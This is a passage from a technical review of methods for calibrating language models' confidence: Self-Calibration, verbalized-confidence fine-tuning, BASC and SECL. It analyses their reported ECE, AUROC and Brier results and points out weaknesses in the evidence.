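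In that case the remaining calibration error cannot be overconfidence alone. A model that reports 100% for every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, and ECE can exceed that rate only if some confidences are too low. DeepSeek's error rate on GSM8K after training was 24.6%, well below its ECE of 40.03. By the same test, the trained Qwen gave low confidence to many right answers on GSM8K (ECE 16.88, error rate 11.3%) and SVAMP (24.49 and 8.0%). On both sets, reporting 100% every time would have given a lower ECE. The even spread of training targets would push the model toward underconfidence, but so would other flaws in the training.

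### Where the gains came from

Qwen has the largest drops in the table, mostly because its raw score was so poorly calibrated. It answered 89.41% of the GSM8K questions correctly and had an ECE of 87.39. If its confidences were too low throughout, they averaged about 2%. Under the same assumption, they averaged zero on Object Counting, where the ECE and the accuracy were both 72.41.

A score like this is broken, not just miscalibrated. P(True) in this setup is the probability that the next token is "Yes", without dividing by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Qwen may tend to begin its reply with some other word, which would leave "Yes" near zero however good the answer was. If so, any training on the question-and-reply format would fix the problem. Platt scaling might also have removed much of the error, but Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with a fitted calibrator.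 Qwen's AUROC gains on five of the six sets are better evidence for fine-tuning, because Platt scaling cannot improve a ranking.

Llama is the most informative of the three models because its raw score was reasonable, but its accuracy also changed. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.44% to 80.43% and ECE fell by 9.9 points. If the raw confidences were too high and had not changed, the higher accuracy would have removed only about three of those points, so most of the gain came from better confidence scores. On MathQA, accuracy rose by 8.2 points and ECE fell by only 3.9, so the additional right answers could account for the whole improvement.

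The MathQA figures also have problems. Qwen's raw ECE of 62.35 is higher than both its accuracy (49.85%) and its error rate (50.15%). An ECE that high would require low confidence on many correct answers and high confidence on many wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 72. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* gives a second set of results with much higher accuracies for single answers from the same trained models.

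| Single-answer accuracy on MathQA after training | Calibration results | Voting results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 43.2% | 89.9% |

For Llama and Qwen, the two sets of results agree within three points on the other test sets they share. Different rules for extracting the final answer might explain the mismatch on MathQA. If so, part of the accuracy gain there may come from trained models putting their answers in the expected format more often. Llama's ECE of 8.64 on MathQA is therefore weaker evidence than its 3.79 on GSM8K.

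For a cleaner comparison, Huang and colleagues took about 16 answers per question from each trained model and ran weighted voting twice on the same answers, once with the trained model's P(True) as the weights and once with the original model's. With Llama on MathQA, plain voting was 81.0% correct, voting weighted by the original P(True) 83.4%, and voting weighted by the trained P(True) 83.6%. Across the three models and three test sets, the trained weights improved accuracy over the original ones by 0 to 0.6 points. Even with Qwen, the original P(True) was at most 0.4 points worse, since weighted voting, like the soft vote share, depends only on the relative sizes of the weights.

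When P(True) was used to decide when to stop sampling, training helped more in one case, raising DeepSeek's accuracy on Object Counting from 64.8% to 70.8%. In the other eight cases, it changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The untrained scores thus already provided most of the benefit of using confidence in a vote.

The wording of the self-evaluation question mattered little after training. Six other versions, such as "Does this answer seem right?", gave accuracies close to the original's on MathQA and ARC-Challenge. The model had therefore learned more than how to respond to one fixed prompt.

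### Testing the soft vote share

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama without the soft vote share. They do not say what target replaced it, but it was probably the plain vote share. ECE and accuracy were worse on both test sets they tried.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA ECE | MathQA accuracy | Object Counting ECE | Object Counting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.55 | 44.18 | 27.85 | 60.68 |
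| Full method | 8.64 | 52.34 | 9.69 | 65.88 |
| Without the soft vote share | 10.85 | 52.18 | 16.02 | 61.12 |
| Squared error in place of SmoothL1 | 6.43 | 50.86 | 10.48 | 56.48 |

The last row makes the third hard to trust. SmoothL1 is usually quadratic for gaps below 1 and linear for larger ones. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with that boundary SmoothL1 is half the squared error, and switching to squared error would only double the weight of the confidence loss. Yet the switch lowered the MathQA ECE by 2.2 points, as much as dropping the soft vote share raised it, and cut accuracy on Object Counting by 9.4 points. If Huang and colleagues used the usual boundary, differences of this size can come from a minor setting or from chance. The 6.3-point rise in ECE on Object Counting supports the soft vote share more firmly, but it comes from one model and one test set.

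The experiment also leaves out the ECE of the soft vote share itself on the test questions, so we cannot tell how much of Llama's remaining ECE of 3.79 or 8.64 comes from errors in the votes and how much from imperfect learning. A later study with a different setup found vote shares a worse training target than the model's own true-or-false judgment.

### Training on the share of correct samples

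Other researchers have fine-tuned the confidence that a model states in words. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) claim that training on confidence alone makes a model start to check its work. For each question, they sampled ten solutions and used the fraction whose answer matched the true answer in the dataset as the label. They call these "self-consistency" labels, but the labels are not pseudo-labels because they depend on the true answers.

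Suppose seven of ten solutions to the bike problem had given 40, two 25 and one 20. A vote share would assign 70% to 40, which is wrong. Jang, Choi and colleagues would label all ten solutions 20%, because two of them are right. Wrong answers can't raise this label, however common they are. But every solution to a question gets the same label, so the correct answer, 25, also gets 20%.

Self-Calibration fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 750 GSM8K questions. Each model wrote a solution and then a confidence from 0 to 100, and only the confidence tokens counted toward the loss. The tests used GSM8K and two datasets the models had not trained on, MATH-500 (competition math problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). All figures are percentages, given before and after training.

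| Test set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.7 → 71.3 | 20.7 → 5.7 | 50.6 → 81.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.9 → 69.6 | 19.3 → 5.5 | 49.6 → 67.7 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 → 17.8 | 49.6 → 63.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0 → 56.4 | 37.9 → 25.9 | 59.9 → 60.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.2-3B | 65.4 → 69.5 | 22.5 → 6.5 | 53.9 → 72.6 |
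| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.1 → 56.8 | 16.6 → 11.1 | 54.1 → 61.6 |

After training, GPT-4.1 found self-checking, with phrases such as "let me double-check", in about 20% of Llama's GSM8K solutions, up from under 1.5% before. Solutions with low confidence were longer and contained more checks. The loss did not apply to the solution text, but the same weights produce the solution and the confidence, so training the confidence can also change the solutions.

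A control Llama trained on random confidence labels had accuracy 2.1 points lower, solutions 49 tokens shorter and an ECE about 5 points higher than the Llama trained on real labels. Its ECE was therefore near 10.7, about half the untrained model's 20.7, so roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE came from labels with no information about any question. A model can lower its ECE by stating more moderate numbers, as with the constant confidence in the first section. The longer solutions and most of the gain in accuracy depended on the real labels, which supports the link between confidence training and self-checking.

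The result comes from only two small models trained on one kind of question, and Jang, Choi and colleagues report that some low-confidence solutions fall into long, repetitive loops. When they asked for the confidence before the solution, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, most sharply when no penalty kept the solutions close to the original model's. They also told the model to try another approach on 226 low-confidence questions, and accuracy rose by 21 to 56 points depending on the stated confidence. They did not report how the same instruction affects the remaining questions, so the benefit of choosing questions by confidence is unclear.

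*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that such training can fail. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, on trivia questions. The target confidence again came from the number of correct answers among ten samples, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong content. This left nearly every target at 95%, and the model learned to say 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

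After seeing this failure, Cacioli restored the 893 excluded questions, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, a large improvement in ranking. A control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The stated confidence was still almost always 5% or 95%, since the model had got 84.6% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, an ECE of about 18%, so the stated confidence could not be used as a probability. Accuracy also dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

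Cacioli describes his targets as derived from the model's own sampling and not from an outside judge of correctness, but counting correct samples requires such a judge. The count had an AUROC of 0.999 on his test questions, which reflects the answer key at least as much as the sampling. A vote share is computed without the key, so it could not be expected to come close to that AUROC.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) is closer to Self-Calibration. It sampled ten answers per question, measured how much they differed in meaning, sorted the results into five levels, and trained models to phrase their answers with matching degrees of doubt. The training targets did not depend on an answer key. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConfTuner* that fine-tuning on heuristic estimates of uncertainty has limited effect and generalizes poorly.

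*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often answers at each vote share were right, then trained the model to state that accuracy, with a little random noise added so that it would not memorize a few fixed values. If unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time, their target is about 80%. This removes the average label bias at each vote share, but it requires a set of questions with known answers.

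| Work | Target for the confidence | Uses true answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* | Soft vote share over 32 samples | No |
| *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* | Difference in meaning among 10 samples | No |
| Jang, Choi and colleagues | Fraction of 10 samples that are correct | Yes |
| Cacioli | Number of 10 samples that are correct | Yes |
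| *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* | Accuracy observed at each vote share | Yes |

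## Agreement between two sampled answers: BASC, 2026

Self-Calibration sampled 32 solutions to each of its 18,000 training questions and then changed the model's weights. A calibrator fitted outside the model leaves the weights unchanged and can work with far fewer samples. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) trained such a calibrator on vote shares over 100 answers per question in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*. Their revised version, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, introduced BASC, which uses two answers instead of 100 and records only whether they match.

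Both versions are designed to give a confidence for a single answer. One of their examples is a mathematics tutor that runs on students' phones in many languages. The phone can't generate dozens of answers to every question, and having experts mark answers for every language and curriculum would be expensive.

### One match per question

For each unlabelled question, BASC draws one answer, called the anchor, and then a second answer, called the probe, independently of the first. The agreement label B is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Let S be the vote share the anchor would have with unlimited samples. The probe is one more draw from the same model, so it matches the anchor with probability S:

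E[B | question, anchor] = S

A single label B is a very rough measurement of the vote share S, because B is always 0 or 1, even when S is 0.8. But B is unbiased, meaning it equals S on average, and a calibrator only needs averages over many questions. Suppose 1,000 anchors all have the same raw score, with the following invented vote shares.

| Vote share of the anchor | Questions | Expected matches |
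|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Average: 0.75 | 1,000 | 750 |

The developer doesn't need to know which row a question belongs to. The expected fraction of matches is 0.75, the same as the average vote share.

Drawing two answers per question also makes good use of a limited number of samples. If a developer can sample 2,000 answers to questions like these, drawing two answers to each of 1,000 questions estimates the average vote share with a standard error of 0.014. Drawing 100 answers to each of 20 questions gives a standard error of 0.064, because 20 questions are a small sample however precisely each one is measured. Drawing 100 answers to each of the 1,000 questions takes 50 times the computation and only reduces the standard error from 0.014 to 0.009.

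The revision also changed which answer gets the label. In the 100-sample version, Zollo and colleagues labelled a response that carried the majority answer. In the bike example, that response would get the label 0.7, while an answer drawn at random has an average vote share of 0.54. BASC labels a randomly drawn answer, which is what users of a deployed model see. The anchors were sampled at temperature 0.6 and the probes at 0.7, so B estimates how often a slightly more random version of the model would repeat the answer.

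### Fitting the calibrator

BASC needs a raw score for each anchor. The simplest choice is the token probability, here the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The alternative is a learned score, for which Zollo and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the agreement label from the model's embedding of the question and response, a long list of numbers read from inside the model after the last token.

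Isotonic regression then converts the score into a confidence, using agreement labels from questions not used to learn the score. Here is an invented example with eight questions.

| Raw score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted confidence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

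Two mismatches at higher scores follow the match at 0.58, so the three questions form one block with a confidence of 1/3. The same happens from 0.74 to 0.88. A new answer takes the confidence of the nearest score in the table, so a score of 0.71 gives a confidence of 0.33.

Fitting the isotonic regression on separate questions matters most when the score is learned. When an embedding has more dimensions than there are training questions, a logistic regression can separate matches from mismatches almost perfectly on those questions, even if it predicts poorly on others. Isotonic regression fitted to the same questions would then produce confidences near 0 and 1, much like the circular fits described earlier.

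### The guarantee

Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibrated confidence approaches the vote share as the number of questions grows. The proof relies on a theorem by Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. If n questions go into the isotonic fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ECE against agreement ≤ K × n^(−1/6) × √log(n/δ)

where K is a constant that does not depend on the model, the score or the questions. Here the ECE is the calibration error on new questions from the same distribution, without binning.

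The theorem holds because isotonic regression on labels of 0 and 1 cannot produce many different confidences. Each confidence is the average label in a block of neighbouring questions, and small blocks allow few distinct averages. A block of one question can only give 0 or 1, a block of two adds 1/2, and a block of three adds 1/3 and 2/3. By Rossellini and colleagues' formula, 200 questions can produce at most 31 different confidences. Most questions must therefore share a block with several others, which makes the block averages less subject to chance. Labels that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as finely measured vote shares, could give all 200 questions their own confidence, so the proof does not cover them. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because it gives a different confidence to every different score and never forms groups whose accuracy could be checked.

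Among all answers that receive confidence c, the average agreement B equals the average vote share S, so the ECE is the same against either one. BASC therefore never has to estimate the vote share of any individual question.

The bound is very loose. An ECE can never exceed 1, but with the constants in the proof, the largest possible number of different confidences and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above 1 until there are about 1.6 billion questions. If the fitted function has only ten different confidences, the bound drops below 1 at about 7,000 questions, which is still more than BASC used. Rossellini and colleagues think the true error usually shrinks faster, like n^(−1/3), so halving it would take about 8 times as many questions rather than the 64 times implied by the proven rate. Evidence that a few hundred questions are enough has to come from experiments.

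The guarantee also does not ensure that the confidence is useful. If the raw score is the same for every answer, BASC gives them all the overall agreement rate as their confidence and still satisfies the bound.

Finally, the theorem bounds only the error measured against the vote share. The label bias can add to that error, as the inequality at the end of the worked example showed, and more unlabelled questions do not reduce the bias.

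### Results on nine models

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Five were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two came from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and two were small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K and from eight of the languages in PolyMath, a multilingual collection of problems. The factual questions came from SciQ (science), TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset. Three models did not follow the answer format on the factual questions reliably enough to be scored, so there were 18 combinations of model and dataset for factual questions, the same number as for mathematics.

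| Source of the confidence | Answers needed per new question | Average ECE over 36 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 1 | 0.197 |
| BASC on token probability | 1 | 0.069 |
| BASC with a learned score | 1 | 0.083 |
| Vote share over 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 |
| Calibrator fitted to correctness labels | 1 | 0.051 |

BASC applied to the token probability removed about two thirds of the raw score's error and came within 0.02 of a calibrator with access to the answer key. Surprisingly, it also had a lower ECE than the vote share it was trained to predict.

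Pooling can produce this result without any new information about correctness. Suppose half of the answers have a vote share of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a vote share of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.4. The vote share is off by 0.1 in both halves, so its ECE is 0.1. If the token probability does not distinguish the halves, BASC assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6, which equals the overall accuracy, so BASC's ECE is zero. But its Brier score is worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.21 for the vote share, because a constant confidence does not separate the more accurate half from the less accurate one.

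In the experiments, too, BASC did worse than the 100-sample vote share on Brier score and AUROC. The 100-sample version's calibrator also used a learned score and needed one answer per new question, but it was trained on vote shares over 100 samples.

| Dataset | Brier score: token probability | Calibrator | 100-sample vote share | AUROC: token probability | Calibrator | 100-sample vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
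| GSM8K | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.655 | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| PolyMath | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.661 | 0.767 | 0.876 |
| SciQ | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | 0.304 | 0.184 | 0.151 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.841 |

The learned score ranks answers better than the token probability on all four datasets, but it closes only part of the gap to repeated sampling. Applying BASC to the token probability barely changes its ranking. A developer who wants a believable average confidence for a batch of answers could therefore use the simple token-probability version. For choosing which answers to send to a human, the learned score is probably better, and 100 samples are better still if the extra computation is acceptable.

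Zollo and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a calibrator for the 100-sample version on the embedding of the question without the response. On PolyMath its ECE was 0.069, slightly below the full calibrator's 0.071, but its AUROC was 0.697, compared with 0.767. On SciQ its ECE was 0.053, compared with 0.057, and its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.672. The question-only score can still be useful because it lets a system decline a question before generating an answer. For the two DeepSeek models, Zollo and colleagues estimate that declining 20% of questions this way could raise accuracy on the rest by about 10 points and save about 20% of the cost.

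Other choices made less difference. The embeddings can come from a different model, which helps when the answering model is available only through a company's interface. With embeddings from Gemma3-4B, a small open model, the Brier score was 0.100 on mathematics and 0.210 on factual questions, compared with 0.102 and 0.208 with the answering model's own. Changing the sampling temperature to 0.5 or 0.9 also had little effect. With five samples per question, the calibrator already had less than half the ECE of the best rival method that used a single answer and no labels, and it kept improving up to 100 samples.

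Among those alternatives, the token probability of the final answer alone did worse than the token probability of the whole response. The reasoning usually already contains the answer, so the model assigns a probability close to 1 to repeating it. Confidence from each Qwen3 model's pretrained base model also did much worse than the vote share.

Zollo and colleagues then tested whether the confidence helps another system make decisions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, a Qwen3 model's SciQ answers with the calibrator's confidence, and asked it for its own answers. Averaged over the five Qwen3 models, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.13, compared with 0.21 when the confidence came from raw token probabilities. These errors use a variant of ECE that squares each gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, then takes the root, which usually gives somewhat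 higher values. With help from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which gets about 40% of the SciQ questions right, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.06, but its accuracy also fell, from 69% to 63%.

### Mathematics and factual questions

The 100-sample vote share had an average ECE of 0.090, with 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions. Because the vote share is both the confidence and the soft label, its ECE directly measures the average size of the label bias, apart from a little sampling noise. Vote shares therefore differ from accuracy by about 4 points on mathematics and about 14 on factual questions, and BASC's labels carry this bias.

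The calibrator does not necessarily end up with all of this bias. BASC's error on token probabilities averaged 0.069 over 36 combinations, half of them factual, so its error on factual questions was at most 0.138, even if it made no error on mathematics. If the vote share had been too high at every level, pooling could not have reduced the error, and BASC's error on these questions would have been about 0.144. Some of the bias was therefore probably in opposite directions and cancelled, as in the example with two halves. A developer without correctness labels cannot know whether this will happen on a new task.

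The models were also much better at the mathematics. The accuracies that Zollo and colleagues report average 84% for mathematics and 50% for factual questions. Only a wrong answer can get a false-positive label, so such labels can make up at most 16% of the total for mathematics and at most 50% for factual questions.

Results on harder mathematics support this explanation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes tests on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The majority answer of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average vote share of 0.46 but was right only 17% of the time, and the ECE was 0.30. We should not expect the vote share's calibration error to be as low on problems the model usually gets wrong as it is on GSM8K and PolyMath.

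The vote share's calibration error also varied between datasets within each group. For the five Qwen3 models in the 100-sample version, the error, again with squared gaps, was 0.057 on GSM8K and 0.098 on PolyMath. On the factual datasets, it was 0.076 on TriviaQA, 0.111 on SciQ and 0.168 on WebQuestions. The error was lower on TriviaQA than on PolyMath, even though the models answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Over all models in this version, it was 0.078 for mathematics and 0.118 for factual questions, a smaller difference than in the revision.

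Some of the gap may come from how Zollo and colleagues matched answers. For mathematics, they use exact equality to compare two samples and to check an answer against the key. A right answer in an unusual form counts as wrong and usually also fails to match the other samples, so the two measurements err together. For factual questions, they compare samples by meaning, but count an answer as correct if it contains the listed answer or the listed answer contains it. This rule marks a correct paraphrase that shares no wording with the list as wrong, even if all the other samples agree with it, and the error looks like label bias. The rule can also accept wrong answers, such as "George Washington Carver" where the key lists "George Washington". The 0.144 therefore includes some error in the answer checks, though probably not enough to account for most of the difference from mathematics.

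### Other languages and datasets

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. To test what happens when they don't, Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one kind of question and tested on another, using the seven models with at least 4 billion parameters. They split PolyMath's eight languages into two groups in four ways, for example Romance languages against the rest, and calibrated on each group in turn. They also transferred calibrators between GSM8K and PolyMath in both directions, and between all pairs of the three factual datasets.

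The table gives the results of the 100-sample version, with calibration errors based on squared gaps.

| What changes | Calibration error: token probability | Calibrator | Brier score: token probability | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.153 | 0.092 | 0.165 | 0.123 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.111 |
| Factual dataset | 0.283 | 0.134 | 0.301 | 0.232 |

The calibrator helped in all three settings, but the gain between mathematics datasets was small. In one of the revision's shift tests, BASC fitted to token probabilities had a larger error than the original token probabilities.

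This can happen when the raw score is already roughly right for the new questions. Suppose a token probability of 0.85 corresponds to 95% agreement on the calibration questions and 80% accuracy on the new ones. The raw score is off by 0.05, and BASC, which reports 0.95, is off by 0.15. Accuracy can differ greatly between datasets that look similar. The DeepSeek-trained Llama-8B model answered 87% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 46% of PolyMath questions. Because most sampled answers on GSM8K match, a calibrator fitted there learns to report high confidence for most scores. That confidence would be far too high on PolyMath unless the raw scores were low enough there to offset the drop in accuracy.

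If users start asking questions in Indonesian, a developer can refit BASC with only a few hundred of those questions and two answers to each. Refitting corrects the error caused by the change in vote shares. If the model also repeats the same wrong answer more often in Indonesian, the new labels will pass that bias on to the new calibrator.

### Consistently wrong models

Zollo and colleagues say the more fundamental limitation of their method is that a calibrator can only be as good as the vote share it learns from. If a model is consistently wrong and its samples mostly agree, the calibrator may learn to give the wrong answers high confidence. They add that one might argue such a model should not be deployed anyway.

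That reply works only if someone can recognize such a model, and without correctness labels it looks the same as a consistently right one. It also depends on consistent error being a property of a whole model, but a model can be reliable on one task and not on another. Qwen3-14B answered 95% of GSM8K questions correctly and 46% of those in WebQuestions. A company could reasonably deploy it as a mathematics tutor and then find that students also ask it about history.

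Much stronger models can also make many of their mistakes consistently. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two frontier model families on four sets of financial questions and measured how consistent each answer stayed under ten kinds of variation. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. BASC would label most of these answers as matches, because a second answer from the same model would usually repeat the mistake.

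## The model's own true-or-false judgment: SECL, 2026

BASC learns from whether a model repeats its answer, so it cannot flag a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Self-evaluation might catch some of these mistakes, because the answer a model is most likely to write is not always the one it rates highest. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The candidate with the highest generation probability also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions.

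In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Mohamed Rissal Hedna and colleagues used P(True) as a training target. Their method, SECL, adjusts a model's stated confidence in its answers as the model works through a stream of questions. They call the method label-free, and the weight updates use no labels, but several choices made around those updates do.

### Normalizing against distractors

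A high P(True) is weak evidence by itself, because a model tends to affirm whatever answer it is shown. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility. A model with little information about a man named Kang Ji-hwan might put 60% on the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% on 1990, although both can't be true. They tested for this on the 1,000 questions by adding up P(True) over each question's ten candidates, correcting for duplicates. The total should not exceed 1 when only one candidate can be right. The mean and median totals were higher on the questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

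Their remedy, DINCO, adds up P(True) for the answer and a set of distractors (plausible alternative answers), and divides the answer's P(True) by that total when it exceeds 1. It then averages the result with a vote share. DINCO's ECE was lower than the best rival method's by 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. With ten model calls, DINCO also did better than a vote share over 100 samples.

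SECL keeps only the normalization. On multiple-choice questions the distractors are the other options, and on open questions the model writes four alternatives itself. The target is

P(True of the answer)^(1/τ) / Σ P(True of each candidate)^(1/τ)

where the sum includes the answer. The temperature τ exaggerates differences between candidates when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Here is the bike problem again, with invented values of P(True) and τ = 0.7, the setting for Llama 3.2-3B.

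| Candidate | P(True) | P(True)^(1/0.7) | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (the model's answer) | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 / 1.66 = 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 35 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.52, mostly because the model also gave 40 a substantial score. If it had given all five candidates 0.9, each would normalize to 0.20, the same as a random guess among five.

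Hedna and colleagues give two versions of this formula. The one in their methods section uses exp(P(True)/τ) in place of the power, which would give 0.36 in the example. It can't have produced their results. At τ = 3.0, the setting for Llama 3.1-8B, the score from this version stays below 0.33 on any question with three or four distractors. That model was right 64.6% of the time and the normalized score had an ECE of 0.120, so the average score must have been above 0.52. The version in the appendix takes the logarithm of P(True) first, which gives the formula above, and its score can reach 1.

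SECL's formula uses only the relative sizes of the scores, so it can raise a confidence as well as lower it. Suppose the model gives its own answer a P(True) of 0.2 and each of four distractors 0.05. DINCO would leave the answer at 0.2, since the total is only 0.4, while SECL would raise it to 0.64. That may be reasonable on a multiple-choice question, where one of the options has to be right. On an open question, all five candidates may be wrong, as the low raw scores suggest.

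### Moving the stated confidence

The model ends each answer with a digit from 0 to 9 that stands for a confidence range (7 means 70–80%). SECL reads the probability of every digit and averages the midpoints of the ranges, so the stated confidence c always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Writing t for the normalized value, the training target for that question is

c + 0.5 × (t − c, limited to between −0.15 and 0.15)

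If the stated confidence is 0.85 and the normalized value is 0.52, SECL reduces the gap from −0.33 to −0.15 and sets the target at 0.775. The target for any question is at most 0.075 away from the stated confidence, which limits the effect of one unusual P(True). If the two values are in the same or neighbouring ranges, SECL skips the question.

The updates go into LoRA adapters, small matrices added to some of the model's layers, which total 0.01–0.02% of the model's parameter count. The updates carry over from one question to the next. P(True) always comes from the original model without the adapters, because otherwise the model would learn from targets that its own training had already shifted, much like the circular fits described earlier.

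SECL tracks how uncertain the model is about its next token after reading each question. When this uncertainty rises far enough above its running average, SECL starts a burst of 50 questions on which it can train the model. Outside these bursts, the model only answers and states its confidence. The share of questions used for training ranged from 5.9% for Gemma 2-2B to 25.6% for Llama 3.2-3B.

### Results on four models

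Hedna and colleagues tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions), in that order.

| Model | ECE: stated | Normalized P(True) | SECL | AUROC: stated | Normalized P(True) | SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
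| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini (3.8B) | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

The ECE fell by 56–78%, and overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Two more runs on Llama 3.2-3B with different random seeds gave ECEs of 0.050 and 0.039, so the drop on that model was not due to the choice of seed.

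Training raised AUROC on Llama 3.2-3B but lowered it on the other three models, leaving Phi close to chance. On all four models, AUROC after training was well below that of the normalized P(True), so the training passed on the general level of the target but little of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier scores on Gemma and Phi after training were 0.254 and 0.251, worse than the 0.250 and 0.223 from assigning every answer the model's overall accuracy. A developer without labels doesn't know that accuracy, but the comparison shows that the trained confidence carried little information about individual answers.

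SECL also has a lower ECE than its own target on every model. Hedna and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalizes beyond its training signal. Hedna's master's thesis, submitted in June 2026, repeats the claim but also states that SECL's calibration can never exceed that of its signal. A simpler explanation, as with BASC, is that errors cancel when answers are pooled. The ECE in the table is calculated on pooled answers from four datasets, on which the models' accuracy differs greatly. The next table instead averages the separate ECEs of the four datasets.

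| Model | Pooled ECE: stated → SECL | Mean ECE within datasets: stated → SECL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.198 → 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.225 → 0.106 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.273 → 0.191 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.252 → 0.174 |

Both Llama models still improved by more than half, but the improvement shrank from 78% to 30% for Gemma and from 56% to 31% for Phi. Gemma got only 18% of the GSM8K questions right and had an ECE of 0.356 there after training. On ARC-Challenge it got 73% right, with an ECE of 0.144. If its confidences were too high on the mathematics and too low on the science, they averaged about 0.54 and 0.58. Gemma would then have given roughly the same confidence on questions it usually missed as on questions it usually got right, and the two errors would have offset each other in the pooled figure.

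The loss of ranking is clearest on TruthfulQA. Normalized P(True) separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.818 on Llama 3.2-3B, 0.771 on Phi and 0.729 on Gemma. After training, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.454, 0.407 and 0.343, in the same order. These values are below 0.5, which means wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

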